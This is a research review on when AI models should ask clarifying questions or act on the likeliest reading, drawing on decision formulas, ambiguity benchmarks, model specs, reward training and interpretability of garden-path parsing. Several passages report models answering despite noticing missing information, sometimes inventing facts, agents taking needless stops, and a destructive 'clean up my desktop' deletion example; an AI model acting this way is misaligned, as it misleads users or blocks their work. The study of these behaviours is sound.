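| Inference | Llama 2 7B | 0.531 | 15% |
| Inference | Llama 2 13B | 0.544 | 32% |
| Translation | GPT-3 | 0.512 | 24% |

In the first row, GPT-3 on AmbigQA, Intent-Sim captured almost half of the improvement with fewer than a third of the questions. It prevented about one wrong answer for every six questions, so asking is worthwhile when a mistake is six times as bad as an extra question, rather than ten times. But a simpler method, which samples answers and measures how much they disagree, did equally well there.

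Intent-Sim had the best AUROC in four of the six settings, and its lead over every other method was statistically significant in three of those. But the scores are low, and in half of the settings it captured less at this budget than random choice would have. Zhang and Choi's results therefore support the claim that common readings dominate in ordinary factual questions, but their models could barely identify the exceptions. Current models are far more capable and may do this much better.

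### A robot that acts before the sentence ends

A robot that takes spoken instructions can commit to a reading while the user is still talking. If there is only one red cup on the table, "could you grab the red cup" is enough to identify it, even if the speaker then spends another fifteen words, and more than four seconds, saying where it is and where to bring it. *EarlyCommit* (Khan, 2026) presents a system that tries to use that time and makes the probability of the likeliest reading explicit.

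After every word, a text classifier gives each object on the table a probability. The robot commits to the top object once its probability reaches a threshold $\tau$, and it never revises that choice. Below the threshold it waits for the next word, and if the sentence ends without a commitment, it asks which object the speaker means. At the end of the sentence, $\tau$ corresponds to $1 - c/(qL)$, the value of $p$ at which the decision rule starts to favour acting. With $q = 0.9$, a threshold of 0.9 is appropriate when a wrong grasp is about eleven times as bad as a question.

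Khan tested the system on computer-generated instructions, 1,500 for each condition, including 250 that remained ambiguous to the end. On clear instructions in familiar wording, it chose the right object 99.8% of the time, never chose a wrong one, and saved 0.79 seconds on average. It typically committed at the earliest word that settled which object was meant, so nothing later in the sentence would have changed the choice.

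Khan then replaced some words with synonyms and simulated mishearings that were new to the classifier. At a threshold of 0.9, the system now committed to the right object on 56% to 77% of the clear instructions and to a wrong one on 3.9% to 5.0%. It still saved 0.79 to 1.06 seconds. It also committed on 3.6% to 4.8% of the ambiguous instructions, at most 12 of the 250. Khan counts all of these as false commits, even when the robot happened to pick the intended object. This supports acting early, because the robot seldom acted when it should have asked.

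The probabilities were less reliable. On unfamiliar language, when the classifier's top probability was above 0.9, it averaged 0.98, but the top object was right only 92% to 95% of the time. That is still better than the 90% accuracy that a threshold of 0.9 is meant to ensure, but a user who wanted fewer mistakes could not get them by raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.95. Doing so changed no decisions, because the first probability to pass 0.85 had always passed 0.95 as well. The robot chose a wrong object on about 4% to 5% of the clear instructions wherever Khan set the threshold in that range.

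Those figures come after a correction called temperature scaling, which replaces each raw probability $p_k$ with

$$\tilde{p}_k = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

The classifier becomes less confident when $T$ is above 1 and more confident when it is below 1. Khan fitted $T$ on words that the classifier had not seen in training and got 5.29. With only two candidate objects, that turns a probability of 99% into 70%. Fitting on the training words instead gave 0.61, which turns the same 99% into 99.95%. This second fit looked better on familiar language. On unfamiliar language, however, the classifier's probabilities above 90% then averaged 99.7%, but it was right in 82% of those cases. Wrong commits tripled and false commits nearly quadrupled, both to 15.2%.

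Overconfidence of this kind can reverse the decision. Suppose a model estimates $p$ at 0.98 when the true figure is 0.93. With $L = 30$, $q = 0.9$ and $c = 1$, the model's estimate gives 0.54, which is below $c$, so it acts, but the true figure gives 1.89, so it should have asked. When a mistake would do little harm, as in a summary with $L = 3$, the same overconfidence doesn't change the decision.

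Khan used a small classifier that picks from a list of objects, with no physical robot or human speakers, so the percentages won't carry over to a chat assistant. An assistant that writes text may be less able to identify the likeliest reading, because it might not compute a probability for what the user meant. How often its sampled responses follow a reading is a poor estimate of that probability. On the question about trading volume, Opus and Sonnet agents chose dollars at quite different rates, so at most one of those rates can be a good estimate of how likely the researchers were to want dollars.

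### What developers ask of their models

The February 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rulebook for its models, included a line about stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions when appropriate. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists this line among the guidelines, the weakest kind of default. The October 2025 version was closer to the decision rule. It gave the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop" (OpenAI, 2025). To avoid this, OpenAI says, the assistant should work out which actions depend on its assumptions about the user's intent, and ask "as appropriate".

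OpenAI published the current version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI asks models to look beyond the specific instructions they receive while remaining faithful to what people intend. As Mowshowitz (2026) describes the Spec in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a model should address every plausible reading of an ambiguous question if possible. It should check with the user if it expects that they might not endorse the request on reflection, and seek clarification as needed or offer a safer alternative. OpenAI therefore seems to prefer that models hedge on ambiguous questions rather than silently guess what the user meant.

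In the new Spec, OpenAI also criticises a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The passage, which Mowshowitz quotes, is mainly about overriding people's choices for their own good, but a model that silently guesses what someone wants is also deciding privately. Constantin reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, so these rules describe what the company is aiming for.

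Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models puts more weight on character and less on rules of action than the Spec does. Anthropic's advice to developers deals more directly with the drawbacks of stopping. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* has one section for developers whose agents ask for approvals they don't need or hold back routine work, and another on agents that end a turn before the work is done, for instance with an offer to continue. Anthropic presumably wrote these sections because needless stops annoy its customers, which is some reason to take $c$ seriously.

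Asking for approval doesn't always clarify the instruction, though. If the assistant asks only "May I proceed?", the employee can't tell what it takes "old" to mean. If it asks "May I delete these 40 files?" and attaches the list, the employee can see how it interpreted the word and correct it.

### Actions that nobody can undo

The rule requires an assistant to be 99.9% sure before it permanently deletes anything. Neither Khan's classifier nor the models that Zhang and Choi tested came close to recognising when they had reached that level, so an assistant could be right to act in a given case and have no way of knowing it.

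Often the assistant can reduce $L$ rather than raise $p$. If it moves the reports to a holding folder for thirty days, a mistake wastes perhaps ten minutes instead of 1,000. It can also choose an action that fits both readings, such as deleting only the reports that are from before last year and have a newer version. The disputed files are then kept, but the folder stays untidy. The action with the smallest average loss may therefore differ from the one that the likeliest reading calls for, and in these cases the rule of following the likeliest reading fails by the same calculation used to support it.

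An agent can also get $L$ wrong by deciding that nothing real is at stake. Mowshowitz writes that under the new Spec, the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or an evaluation. This instruction has the Spec's highest rank, but OpenAI lowered the rank of its broader principle on controlling and communicating side effects, so users can now explicitly override that principle.

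### Long tasks

Suppose a long task contains twenty small choices. For each one, the most likely reading has a 95% chance of being right, and a wrong reading wastes ten minutes. With $q = 0.9$ and $c = 1$, a model following the rule would act on all twenty, but its chance of getting them all right is only $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%.

The rule still holds when the agent must ask each question separately, because acting on all twenty choices loses ten minutes on average, while asking twenty separate questions loses twenty-one. But if the agent can put all its questions in one message that takes five minutes to answer, the average loss from asking falls to six minutes, which makes asking better. So judging each choice separately can lead the agent to skip a worthwhile question.

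The choices may also depend on one another. Say that a wrong choice wastes ten minutes, plus one more for every later step that builds on it. Then $L$ is 29 for the first of twenty choices, so the agent should ask, but still 10 for the last, so the agent should act. Questions also take the least time at the start, before the user leaves the agent to work overnight.

Corrections can take more work than users expect at the start. Stack Overflow's *Dispatches from O'Reilly* (2026) argues that a rough prompt lets the agent start at once but leaves the user to review the output, explain what they meant, run the tests again and find the next gap. It recommends something between a rough prompt and a full formal specification. In the experiments with instructions in pieces, GPT-4o also did worse after a failed conversation than in a fresh one, even with every detail restated.

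### Choices that the user cannot see

A wrong draft is easy to correct only if the user notices that it is wrong. The developer Roland Leth was building a food journal app that tries to identify which food causes a person's symptoms. In *The model won't question your premise*, Leth (2026) describes testing the app with Claude Code on made-up diaries in which one food secretly made an imaginary person ill. The test had to specify how often the food caused illness. The model picked about half the times the person ate it, and Leth didn't notice.

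That is an easy case, because someone who fell ill every other time would hardly need an app. Leth spent six rounds adjusting the app against these diaries, but the results no longer held when Leth tried a milder reaction. A quick question about the rate would have avoided that work. This is one developer's experience, but it shows that a choice that looks trivial can have a large $L$ if nobody can see it.

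Leth fared better when the choice was visible. In *The model will hand you a confident plan for anything* (2026), Leth recalls that the model proposed keeping a list of categories in another app's settings. Leth asked what would happen with two devices, learned that the settings don't sync, and had the list moved. Nothing in the proposal showed that it was a default, because the model presents considered and arbitrary choices "in the same tone of voice". Leth caught the problem because of experience with apps that sync, and a beginner probably wouldn't have.

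Someone who favours acting on the likeliest reading can accept all of this, because the argument never required the assistant to keep quiet about its choice. Let $h$ be the cost of reading a stated assumption, and $L_s$ the loss if the user spots a wrong reading straight away. Acting and stating the assumption loses

$$h + (1-p)L_s.$$

Suppose the likeliest reading is right with probability $p = 0.8$, and a mistake loses the user 10 minutes if it is hidden but 3 if they spot it at once. If the model acts on that reading and adds a line stating its assumption, which takes a tenth of a minute to read, the user loses 0.7 minutes on average. They lose 1.2 minutes if the model asks first and 2 if it guesses silently. The advantage of stating the assumption disappears if the user skips the line, or if the line comes only after a permanent deletion.

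## The case that models notice ambiguity but answer anyway

If the assistant deletes the old reports without stating its assumption, it may not have detected a second reading of "old", or it may have detected one and answered as if it hadn't because its training rewarded complete answers. People taking an exam often notice that a question is badly worded but answer it anyway, because a guess might earn marks and a note to the examiner won't.

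On this view, models detect more ambiguity than they reveal because of what developers reward. If so, an assistant told to "delete the old reports" will delete them, but the same assistant will list both meanings when asked whether the instruction has more than one. A model that couldn't detect the second meaning would miss it in both cases. The remedy would be to change the model's incentives rather than improve its comprehension.

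### The same questions, answered and judged

Su and Cardie tested the prediction on their sample of 1,000 AmbigQA questions, 575 of them ambiguous. They ran ten models, six from OpenAI, two from Anthropic and two small Qwen models from Alibaba. Each model was asked to answer every question and, in a separate task, to label it ambiguous or unambiguous using a definition of ambiguity in the prompt. GPT-5-nano then marked whether each response from the answering task contained an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question. Su and Cardie ran both tasks twice, once with Wikipedia passages from a search and once without.

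Seven of the ten models answered more than 95% of the ambiguous questions when given no passages, and the lowest rate was 85.7%. No model refused more than 1.7% of these questions. On average, the models asked for clarification on 1.2% of them, and on only 0.4% when given the passages. The passages raised average accuracy from 46% to 55% on ambiguous questions and from 54% to 67% on unambiguous ones.

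Ambiguity didn't prompt the few clarifying questions the models asked. Claude Haiku, which asked most often, asked on 4.9% of the ambiguous questions and 5.4% of the unambiguous ones. Qwen2.5-14B asked on 1.9% and 2.8%, respectively.

The table shows these rates alongside the models' labels. The averages weight both kinds of question equally, so a model that guesses, or always gives the same label, scores about 50%. All columns except the fifth are for bare questions.

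| Model | Correct on ambiguous | Correct on unambiguous | Average | Average with passages | Asked, on ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 48.2% | 61.9% | 63.7% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 38.1% | 59.2% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 94.1% | 54.6% | 59.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 39.5% | 52.4% | 51.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 50.8% | 55.6% | 59.7% | 0.5% |
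| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 58.6% | 59.9% | 62.2% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 69.6% | 62.2% | 67.2% | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 38.4% | 53.6% | 62.4% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 31.8% | 50.8% | 58.4% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 36.7% | 52.4% | 56.1% | 0.3% |

Su and Cardie call the Claude models version 3.5 in their main text but version 4.5 in one appendix table, so it isn't clear which they ran. The other eight models date from before mid-2025.

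### How much the models recognise

"Knowing" overstates what these scores show. GPT-4o labelled 80.3% of the ambiguous questions correctly, but it also labelled 61.9% of the unambiguous ones ambiguous. GPT-4 labelled nearly every question unambiguous. The average score across the ten models is 56.2% on bare questions and 60.3% with the passages. On bare questions, chance alone could explain the scores of GPT-3.5 Turbo and both Qwen models.

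One way to estimate how much recognition remains is to correct for guessing. Suppose a model truly recognises a share $k$ of the ambiguous questions, and calls every other question ambiguous with the same probability $f$, whatever its real status. The share of ambiguous questions that it labels correctly is then $h = k + (1-k)f$, which gives

$$k = \frac{h-f}{1-f}.$$

For GPT-4.1, $h$ is 0.755 and $f$ is 0.518, so $k$ is about 0.49. It would therefore recognise about half of the ambiguous questions, but it asked for clarification on about 0.3% of them. The value of $k$ is 0.35 for Claude Sonnet, 0.10 for GPT-4 and 0.05 for Qwen2.5-14B, and the average is about a quarter. By this estimate, the stronger models still recognise ambiguity much more often than they ask about it, while the weakest hardly recognise it at all. The estimate is crude because the formula treats recognition as all-or-nothing,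 when it probably comes in degrees.

The models were less likely to call an AmbigQA question ambiguous when a rewrite supplied the missing detail, but on average they still did so for 47% of the rewrites, compared with 62% of the originals. When the models were also given passages, the difference shrank to 52% against 59%. Su and Cardie suspect that models take passages as a sign that a question is answerable. That would explain why the models labelled unambiguous questions more accurately with passages, but not why, on average, they called the rewrites ambiguous slightly more often.

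Some of the false alarms may be reasonable. The instructions defined a question as ambiguous if it "could refer to different entities, time periods, or contexts", which is true of almost any question if the reader looks hard enough. Tang and colleagues also found mistakes in AmbigQA's own labels. Even when a model correctly labels a question as ambiguous, it may not have noticed the ambiguity a person would see. The models too often attributed ambiguity to two people or things sharing a name, and too rarely to scope, as in "Where did fighting happen in WWI?", where the answer could be a continent, a front or a single battle.

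### Whether the models noticed while answering

The judge had no label for hedges, so it counted a response as an answer even if the response stated its assumption or answered under two readings. The 95% figure can therefore include hedged answers as well as silent guesses. The judge was also inconsistent. Its instructions defined "only answered" as answering without refusing or asking for clarification, which should cover at least 99.2% of the ambiguous questions for GPT-4.1, but it applied the label to only 91.7%.

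People who favor acting on the most likely reading would add that the models did what the task required, since Su and Cardie told them to answer. A model can also detect a second reading and correctly assign it a low probability. On this view, answering despite the ambiguity is a fault only when a clarifying question or a brief caveat would have been worth the user's time.

A variant of the experiment partly addresses the point about instructions. It was labelled "refuse if ambiguous", which suggests that the models were allowed to decline. GPT-4.1's accuracy on bare ambiguous questions was 52.0% in this variant and 53.2% in the original. If the model had refused the three quarters that it could label as ambiguous, it could have answered at most a quarter correctly, so it evidently still answered most of the questions.

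That result fits a strong habit of answering, but it also fits a model that doesn't look for other readings unless asked. The labelling task gives the model a definition and tells it to search, so success there doesn't show that the model notices ambiguity when it is simply answering. The transcripts would look the same whether the model noticed the ambiguity and answered anyway or could have noticed it but didn't look. Distinguishing the two requires measurements inside the model. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) uses such measurements to support its claim that reasoning models register internally that a problem is unsolvable and then fail to say so.

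### Newer models

The behaviour has changed little in at least two 2026 models. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, gave ambiguous AmbigQA questions to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 without mentioning ambiguity. They turned 1,142 questions into 3,649 conversations, one for each reading, and a simulated user corrected the model whenever it assumed a different reading. The models tended to answer in the first turn and averaged 0.88 and 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation, respectively. They asked almost no repeated or irrelevant questions.

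About 31% of the conversations had no wrong assumption or needless question. A model that always picked one reading of each question and answered without asking would do about as well, matching the user's intended reading in 1,142 of the 3,649 conversations (31%). Rare readings counted as much as common ones, so the figure doesn't show that the guesses were poor.

Dutta and colleagues then told GPT-5.4 to ask for clarification whenever it detected ambiguity. Its wrong assumptions fell from 0.81 to 0.28 per conversation, so it could find many of the right questions when told to look for them. That supports the view that it already had the ability. But conversations also grew from 1.9 turns to 4.2, repeated questions rose from 0.12 to 1.83 per conversation, and accuracy fell from 63.5% to 59.8%. In one recurring pattern, the user explained which sense of "why" they meant, and the model kept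 dividing that sense into finer ones.

*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) reports that prompted models that could ask a clarifying question or give several answers overused both options on AmbigQA. They still answered unambiguous questions directly more often than ambiguous ones, so their choices tracked the ambiguity to some extent.

Models may have become better at recognising ambiguity. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), four models had to find the ambiguities in business tasks. About 96% of the ambiguities Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged were real. Loose wording was the hardest kind to find, with Gemini catching 86% of cases and DeepSeek 55%. These scores are far higher than those Su and Cardie reported, but the tasks are so different that the comparison is weak evidence of progress. Neither this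 study nor Dutta and colleagues' measured both recognition and unprompted behaviour on the same questions, so they don't show how large the gap between the two is for a 2026 model.

Nor is reluctance to ask universal, since one of the coding agents that Ji and colleagues tested asked in nearly half of its runs.

### Why a reward might favour guessing

Su and Cardie attribute the gap to training. Developers reward responses that people rate as helpful, and a model learns not to express its uncertainty if doing so lowers the reward. Su and Cardie don't test this explanation, but its logic is easy to formalize.

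Suppose a grader gives one point for a response that matches the expected answer and nothing for any other response. If the most likely reading is right with probability $p$, and the model knows the answer under each reading, then guessing scores $p$ on average. Asking scores 0 because the grader stops after the first response, so guessing scores higher even when $p$ is 0.05. Now suppose the grader waits for the user's reply, scores the final answer, and deducts something for the interruption. The earlier decision rule then applies, with a one-point loss for a wrong reading, and asking scores higher on average whenever the deduction is less than $1 - p$.

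In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) point out that annotators usually rank possible next responses without seeing where a clarifying question would lead. They speculate that this makes annotators prefer complete but presumptuous answers.

Some preference data leans toward responses without questions. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) examined UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferred and rejected responses that developers use in training. The preferred responses contained a question 13.77% of the time and the rejected ones 18.35%. But the count includes every kind of question, even a closing offer of more help, and language models rather than people judged the responses.

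Shaikh and colleagues also trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on these preferences and compared its replies with those of human helpers in emotional support conversations. As training went on, its clarifying questions coincided less and less with the humans', but they didn't become rarer. Their rate was 0.47% before training and 0.93% after, with margins of error nearly as large as the figures. In a separate set of Llama models trained on human feedback, preference training did reduce the combined rate of clarifying questions, follow-up questions and acknowledgements, by an average of 7% or 12% depending on the method.

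Language models that grade other models' responses also seem to give clarifying questions low scores. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had one such model score responses to underspecified prompts out of 10. Responses that asked for clarification averaged 6.94, and responses that covered several readings averaged 8.48. On a benchmark of real requests, the response that asked for clarification lost five of six comparisons, though six is too few to prove much. Training a model on scores like these would discourage questions, but it would give the model no reason to hide the ambiguity, because responses that covered several readings scored higher.

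The same paper suggests a possible source of silent guesses. One prompt in its data is "Pretend you are a postgresql server." In one response, the model introduces itself as a database server, while in the other it prints a command prompt and waits. Annotators who read the request differently will prefer different responses. Developers commonly train a reward model, which predicts people's ratings, on the majority's choice. Zhang and colleagues found that such models favour one response about as strongly when annotators disagree as when they agree. A language model trained on those scores can score well by following the majority's reading, and gains little by mentioning the other one.

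### People who see the whole conversation

The claim that raters dislike questions is harder to support when people judge complete exchanges. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 130 people discussed a health question of their own with two assistants, in random order and without knowing which was which. One was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other was a version that Google had tuned to seek context. People rated the tuned version as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to them. It also showed its best answer so far in a panel beside its questions, so nobody had to wait for an answer, which may partly explain the higher ratings.

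Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, ran a more controlled comparison with 180 people and six everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment. The half who first answered two clarifying questions reported more satisfaction and a stronger sense that the assistant understood them. Their answers also shaped the recommendation, so better-suited recommendations may explain part of these differences.

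Zheng and colleagues planted an error in two of every three recommendations, such as a smart lock installation that missed the one-week deadline. Participants who had answered questions spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of the faulty ones unchanged. They were especially likely to miss an error in a part of the decision they had been asked about.

These results narrow the reward explanation by ruling out a general dislike of questions, but the cause might still be ratings that stop at the first response. Simply rewarding satisfaction at the end of a conversation instead could teach models to ask questions that make users feel understood and less inclined to check.

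### What reasoning training does

A newer kind of training may matter more than raters' tastes. Developers now train reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check. This scoring is close to that of the grader who gives a point for a match and nothing for a question. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer definitively. One of them, "My dog was prescribed 5mg/kg Prednisone, how much should I give her?", leaves out the dog's weight. A model passed if it abstained in any form, including a clarifying question, a caveat or a plain "I don't know", so some of the hedges that Su and Cardie's judge ignored would count as passes here.

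Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, even on mathematics and science. When the researchers let one of them, s1.1, reason for longer, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse. Doubt often appeared in the reasoning, but the model still gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing fact. The larger Llama models were hardly better at abstaining than the smallest, which suggests that weak comprehension is not the main problem.

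The 24% drop is only indirect evidence about rewards, because both reasoning models learned by imitating reasoning that other models had written. Tülu 3, an open model, provides more direct evidence because its developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention fell in the last stage, which rewarded checkable answers. On questions with missing context, however, the sharp drop came in the first stage, when the model was only imitating example responses. Kirichenko and colleagues think those examples contained too few underspecified prompts. In most other categories, abstention improved during the first two stages, the second of which trained the model on preferences.

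That fits poorly with Shaikh and colleagues' finding that preference training caused the problem and imitation didn't. The two studies measured different things, since correcting a false premise counts as abstention but isn't a clarifying question, but their results still point to different causes.

Newer reasoning models show the same weakness. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models from six families with their ordinary versions, using questions from AbstentionBench and arithmetic problems with one number removed. The prompt warned that information might be missing and told the model to abstain if so. The reasoning versions were better at answering than at abstaining, while the ordinary versions were, if anything, better at abstaining. Yet the reasoning models typically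 identified the missing information within the first quarter of what they wrote. This is stronger evidence of noticing than Su and Cardie's, because the model identifies the gap during the same attempt that ends in an answer.

The most direct way to test the reward explanation is to change the reward. *Abstain-R1* (2026) varied the penalty for wrongly abstaining on answerable questions. With no penalty, the model was best at refusing unanswerable questions and explaining what was missing, but it also refused many answerable ones, and its accuracy fell sharply. Adding a penalty restored much of the accuracy and made the model less likely to abstain. Rewards can therefore change how often a model abstains, though the experiment doesn't show which rewards shaped the commercial models that Su and Cardie tested.

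## Whether a model holds several readings while it processes a request

Training can make a model mention a second reading only if the network still represents that reading or can work it out again. Suppose that by the end of "Delete the old reports" the hidden states fit only the reading in which "old" refers to the reports' dates. To mention the other reading, the model would have to work it out again from the request. If the hidden states still fit both readings, the model chooses between them later, while writing its response, and training only has to change what it writes.

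Outputs alone can't show whether a model holds several readings while it processes a request, so researchers have looked at hidden states, mostly using short sentences taken from studies of human reading.

### The same question about people

Linguists call each possible structure of a sentence a parse, and psychologists have disagreed for decades about whether readers keep one parse in mind or several. For example, the opening "The girl fed the lamb" suggests that a girl gave food to a lamb, but the sentence can continue "was upset because she asked for beef", which means that the girl was served lamb. Linguists call this a garden-path sentence because its opening suggests the wrong parse.

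On a serial account, the reader follows one parse at a time and must repair it or start again on reaching "was". On a parallel account, the reader keeps several parses with different weights, and "was" shifts weight onto one that had little. Some theories fall in between, with a fixed limit on how many parses a reader can keep.

Both accounts predict that readers slow down at "was". *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) describes an experiment in which people took over 300 milliseconds longer to read "was" and the next two words than in a version beginning "The girl who was fed the lamb", which has only one parse. Researchers therefore can't tell from the slowdown alone which account is right. With a language model, they can also inspect and change its internal state.

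### Features for two parses

In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) studied two small models, Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2b. They adapted 72 garden-path sentences, 24 of each of three kinds, and cut each one off before the word that settles its structure. One fragment, "After the politician signed the bill", can continue with a comma if the bill is what the politician signed, or with "was" if "the bill" starts a new clause. Another, "The guitarist knew the song", can end with a full stop or continue with "was".

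Hanna and Mueller also wrote versions with only one parse. "After the politician rejected the bill" makes the bill an object, while "After the politician arrived the bill" rules that out. Both models shifted their probabilities in the right direction on these versions. On the ambiguous fragments, the models favoured the misleading parse in the politician example and the other parse in the guitarist example. Hanna and Mueller dropped the third kind of sentence from the later analyses because neither continuation they were tracking was likely.

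To find out what produced these preferences, they used sparse autoencoders. A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations $\mathbf{x}$ of one part of the model as a longer list of features $\mathbf{f}$, most of which are zero for any given word:

$$\mathbf{f} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e(\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}_d) + \mathbf{b}_e), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_d\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_d.$$

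ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $\mathbf{b}$ so that the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ stays close to $\mathbf{x}$ while few features are active. The autoencoders for Pythia have 32,768 features each.

Hanna and Mueller then estimated how much each feature mattered. Let $m$ be the probability of the continuation that fits the misleading parse minus the probability of the one that fits the other. The exact effect of a feature is the change in $m$ when its activation $a$ is set to zero. Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so they multiplied the activation by the slope of $m$:

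$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}} = a \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}.$$

A feature with activation 0.4 and slope 0.5 has an estimated effect of 0.2. The slope can change as the activation falls, so the researchers averaged it over several points between the original activation and zero. For Pythia, they kept every feature with an effect above 0.1 or below −0.1 and labelled each by hand after looking at the text that activated it most.

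Most features in the early layers detected single words, such as "the". Some later ones detected grammatical roles, including subjects, objects and the ends of subordinate clauses. To check these labels, Hanna and Mueller turned the subject detectors up and the object detectors off at "bill", and adjusted the clause-end detectors to match. Pythia then favoured "was". Changing the same number of random features had no effect. The result also held on nearly 16,000 other sentences.

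The evidence from Gemma is less clear. Pushing the model towards the misleading parse of the guitarist sentences raised the probability of a full stop from about five in a million to four in a thousand and lowered that of "was" to one in a billion. This reversed the preference between the two, but nearly all the probability went to other words.

The researchers checked which of Pythia's labelled features were active on the ambiguous fragments. Features for both parses were active, with average activations between 0.27 and 0.41, and more than half of the features for each parse were active. These averages could include fragments where only one parse had active features, but if every fragment were like that, the two shares couldn't both exceed half. Pythia therefore carried features of both parses at once on at least some fragments.

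A second test used probes trained to predict whether two words are grammatically linked. The probes gave moderate probability to both parses of ambiguous sentences at every layer except the last, where they worked poorly. This is weaker evidence that the model holds both readings than it seems, because the probes also gave some probability to the impossible parse on most of the unambiguous sentences.

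### How complete the picture is

Hanna and Mueller call the selected features and the links between them a circuit. To find out how much of the model's preference a circuit reproduces, they switched off the features outside it and calculated a faithfulness score,

$$F = \operatorname{mean}_x \left[\frac{m(C,x) - m(\varnothing,x)}{m(M,x) - m(\varnothing,x)}\right].$$

$m$ is again the preference for one continuation over the other, measured on the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities. It is taken for the circuit $C$, the full model $M$, and the model with all features off. A perfect circuit scores 1.

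| Fragment | Model | Features in circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The guitarist knew the song" | Pythia-70m | 155 | 0.20 |
| "The guitarist knew the song" | Gemma-2-2b | 179 | 0.07 |
| "After the politician signed the bill" | Pythia-70m | 65 | 3.48 |
| "After the politician signed the bill" | Gemma-2-2b | 182 | 0.23 |

A score of 0.20 means that the circuit reproduces a fifth of the preference. A score of 3.48 means that the circuit's preference is more than three times as strong as it should be, probably because many features that would weaken it are missing. A score close to 1 requires many hundreds of features in Pythia and over a thousand in Gemma, too many to label by hand.

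The claim that both parses are active holds even if some features were missed, because it requires only that some features for each parse influence the output. Missed features would undermine claims about the parses' relative weight, though. Hanna and Mueller write that most of the active features correspond to one reading, but if they missed many features for the misleading parse, the count is weak evidence of how strongly the model favors that reading.

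### Questions asked afterwards

After reading "The boy fed the chicken smiled", people often say yes when asked whether the boy fed the chicken, although the sentence means that someone fed the boy. Hanna and Mueller asked the models similar questions. Each sentence had one question whose correct answer was yes and one whose correct answer was no. Pythia got 50% right, no better than chance. Gemma got 83.3% right for sentences like the guitarist's and 70.9% for those like the politician's.

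Gemma did not appear to use its earlier parse to answer. The features behind its answers had an overlap with the parsing features of 0% for one kind of sentence and 0.2% for the other, and changing the parsing features hardly affected the answers. Many of the features that most influenced the answers simply favoured "Yes" or "No", and some of the "Yes" features were active on phrases like "Of course".

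Gemma's circuits had low faithfulness, so there may be overlap among features they missed. Still, the result suggests that asking a model later which reading it followed may be unreliable. Su and Cardie's models labelled ambiguity and answered in separate tasks, and the labels may have depended on quite different features from the answers.

A discarded parse can still affect what the model predicts next. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) starts from an experiment in which people read a garden-path sentence and then completed a fragment such as "While the nurse washed". They gave "washed" an object 33.6% of the time, compared with 29.1% after a version in which a comma removed the ambiguity. The paper reports that traces of the abandoned parse also appear in language models' later predictions. This is compatible with Gemma's results, because continuing a text and answering a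 question about it can use different features.

Behavioural studies are consistent with a model holding either one reading or several. *When the LM misunderstood the human chuckled* (Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant, 2025) found that people and a large set of models struggled with questions about garden-path sentences. Paraphrasing and image-generation tasks gave similar results. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the reasoning model R1 writes slightly longer reasoning about garden-path sentences than about simpler counterparts. A model might write more because it followed one parse and had to recover, or because it held two and compared them.

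### Another way of dividing hidden states

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, question whether sparse autoencoders suit this problem. A standard autoencoder treats the features at each token as independent of those at earlier tokens. But they found that about 500 tokens of context could account for up to 80% of the variation in a hidden state.

Their alternative splits each hidden state into a part that the context predicts and a part that is new at the current word. They tried both methods on Gemma-2-2B with 50 garden-path sentences, each paired with an unambiguous one. For example, "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb and "the old" are the people on board, was paired with "The sailors man the boat". When they grouped words by the similarity of their standard features, the groups suggested the misleading parse, with "the old man" as a person. When they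 used the predictable part instead, the groups matched the correct parse.

The reading a model appears to favor may therefore depend partly on the tool used to examine it. A standard autoencoder may overstate the misleading parse, which is another reason not to infer the relative weights of the two readings from Hanna and Mueller's features. The finding that both sets of features are present is less affected, because changing those features changed the model's output.

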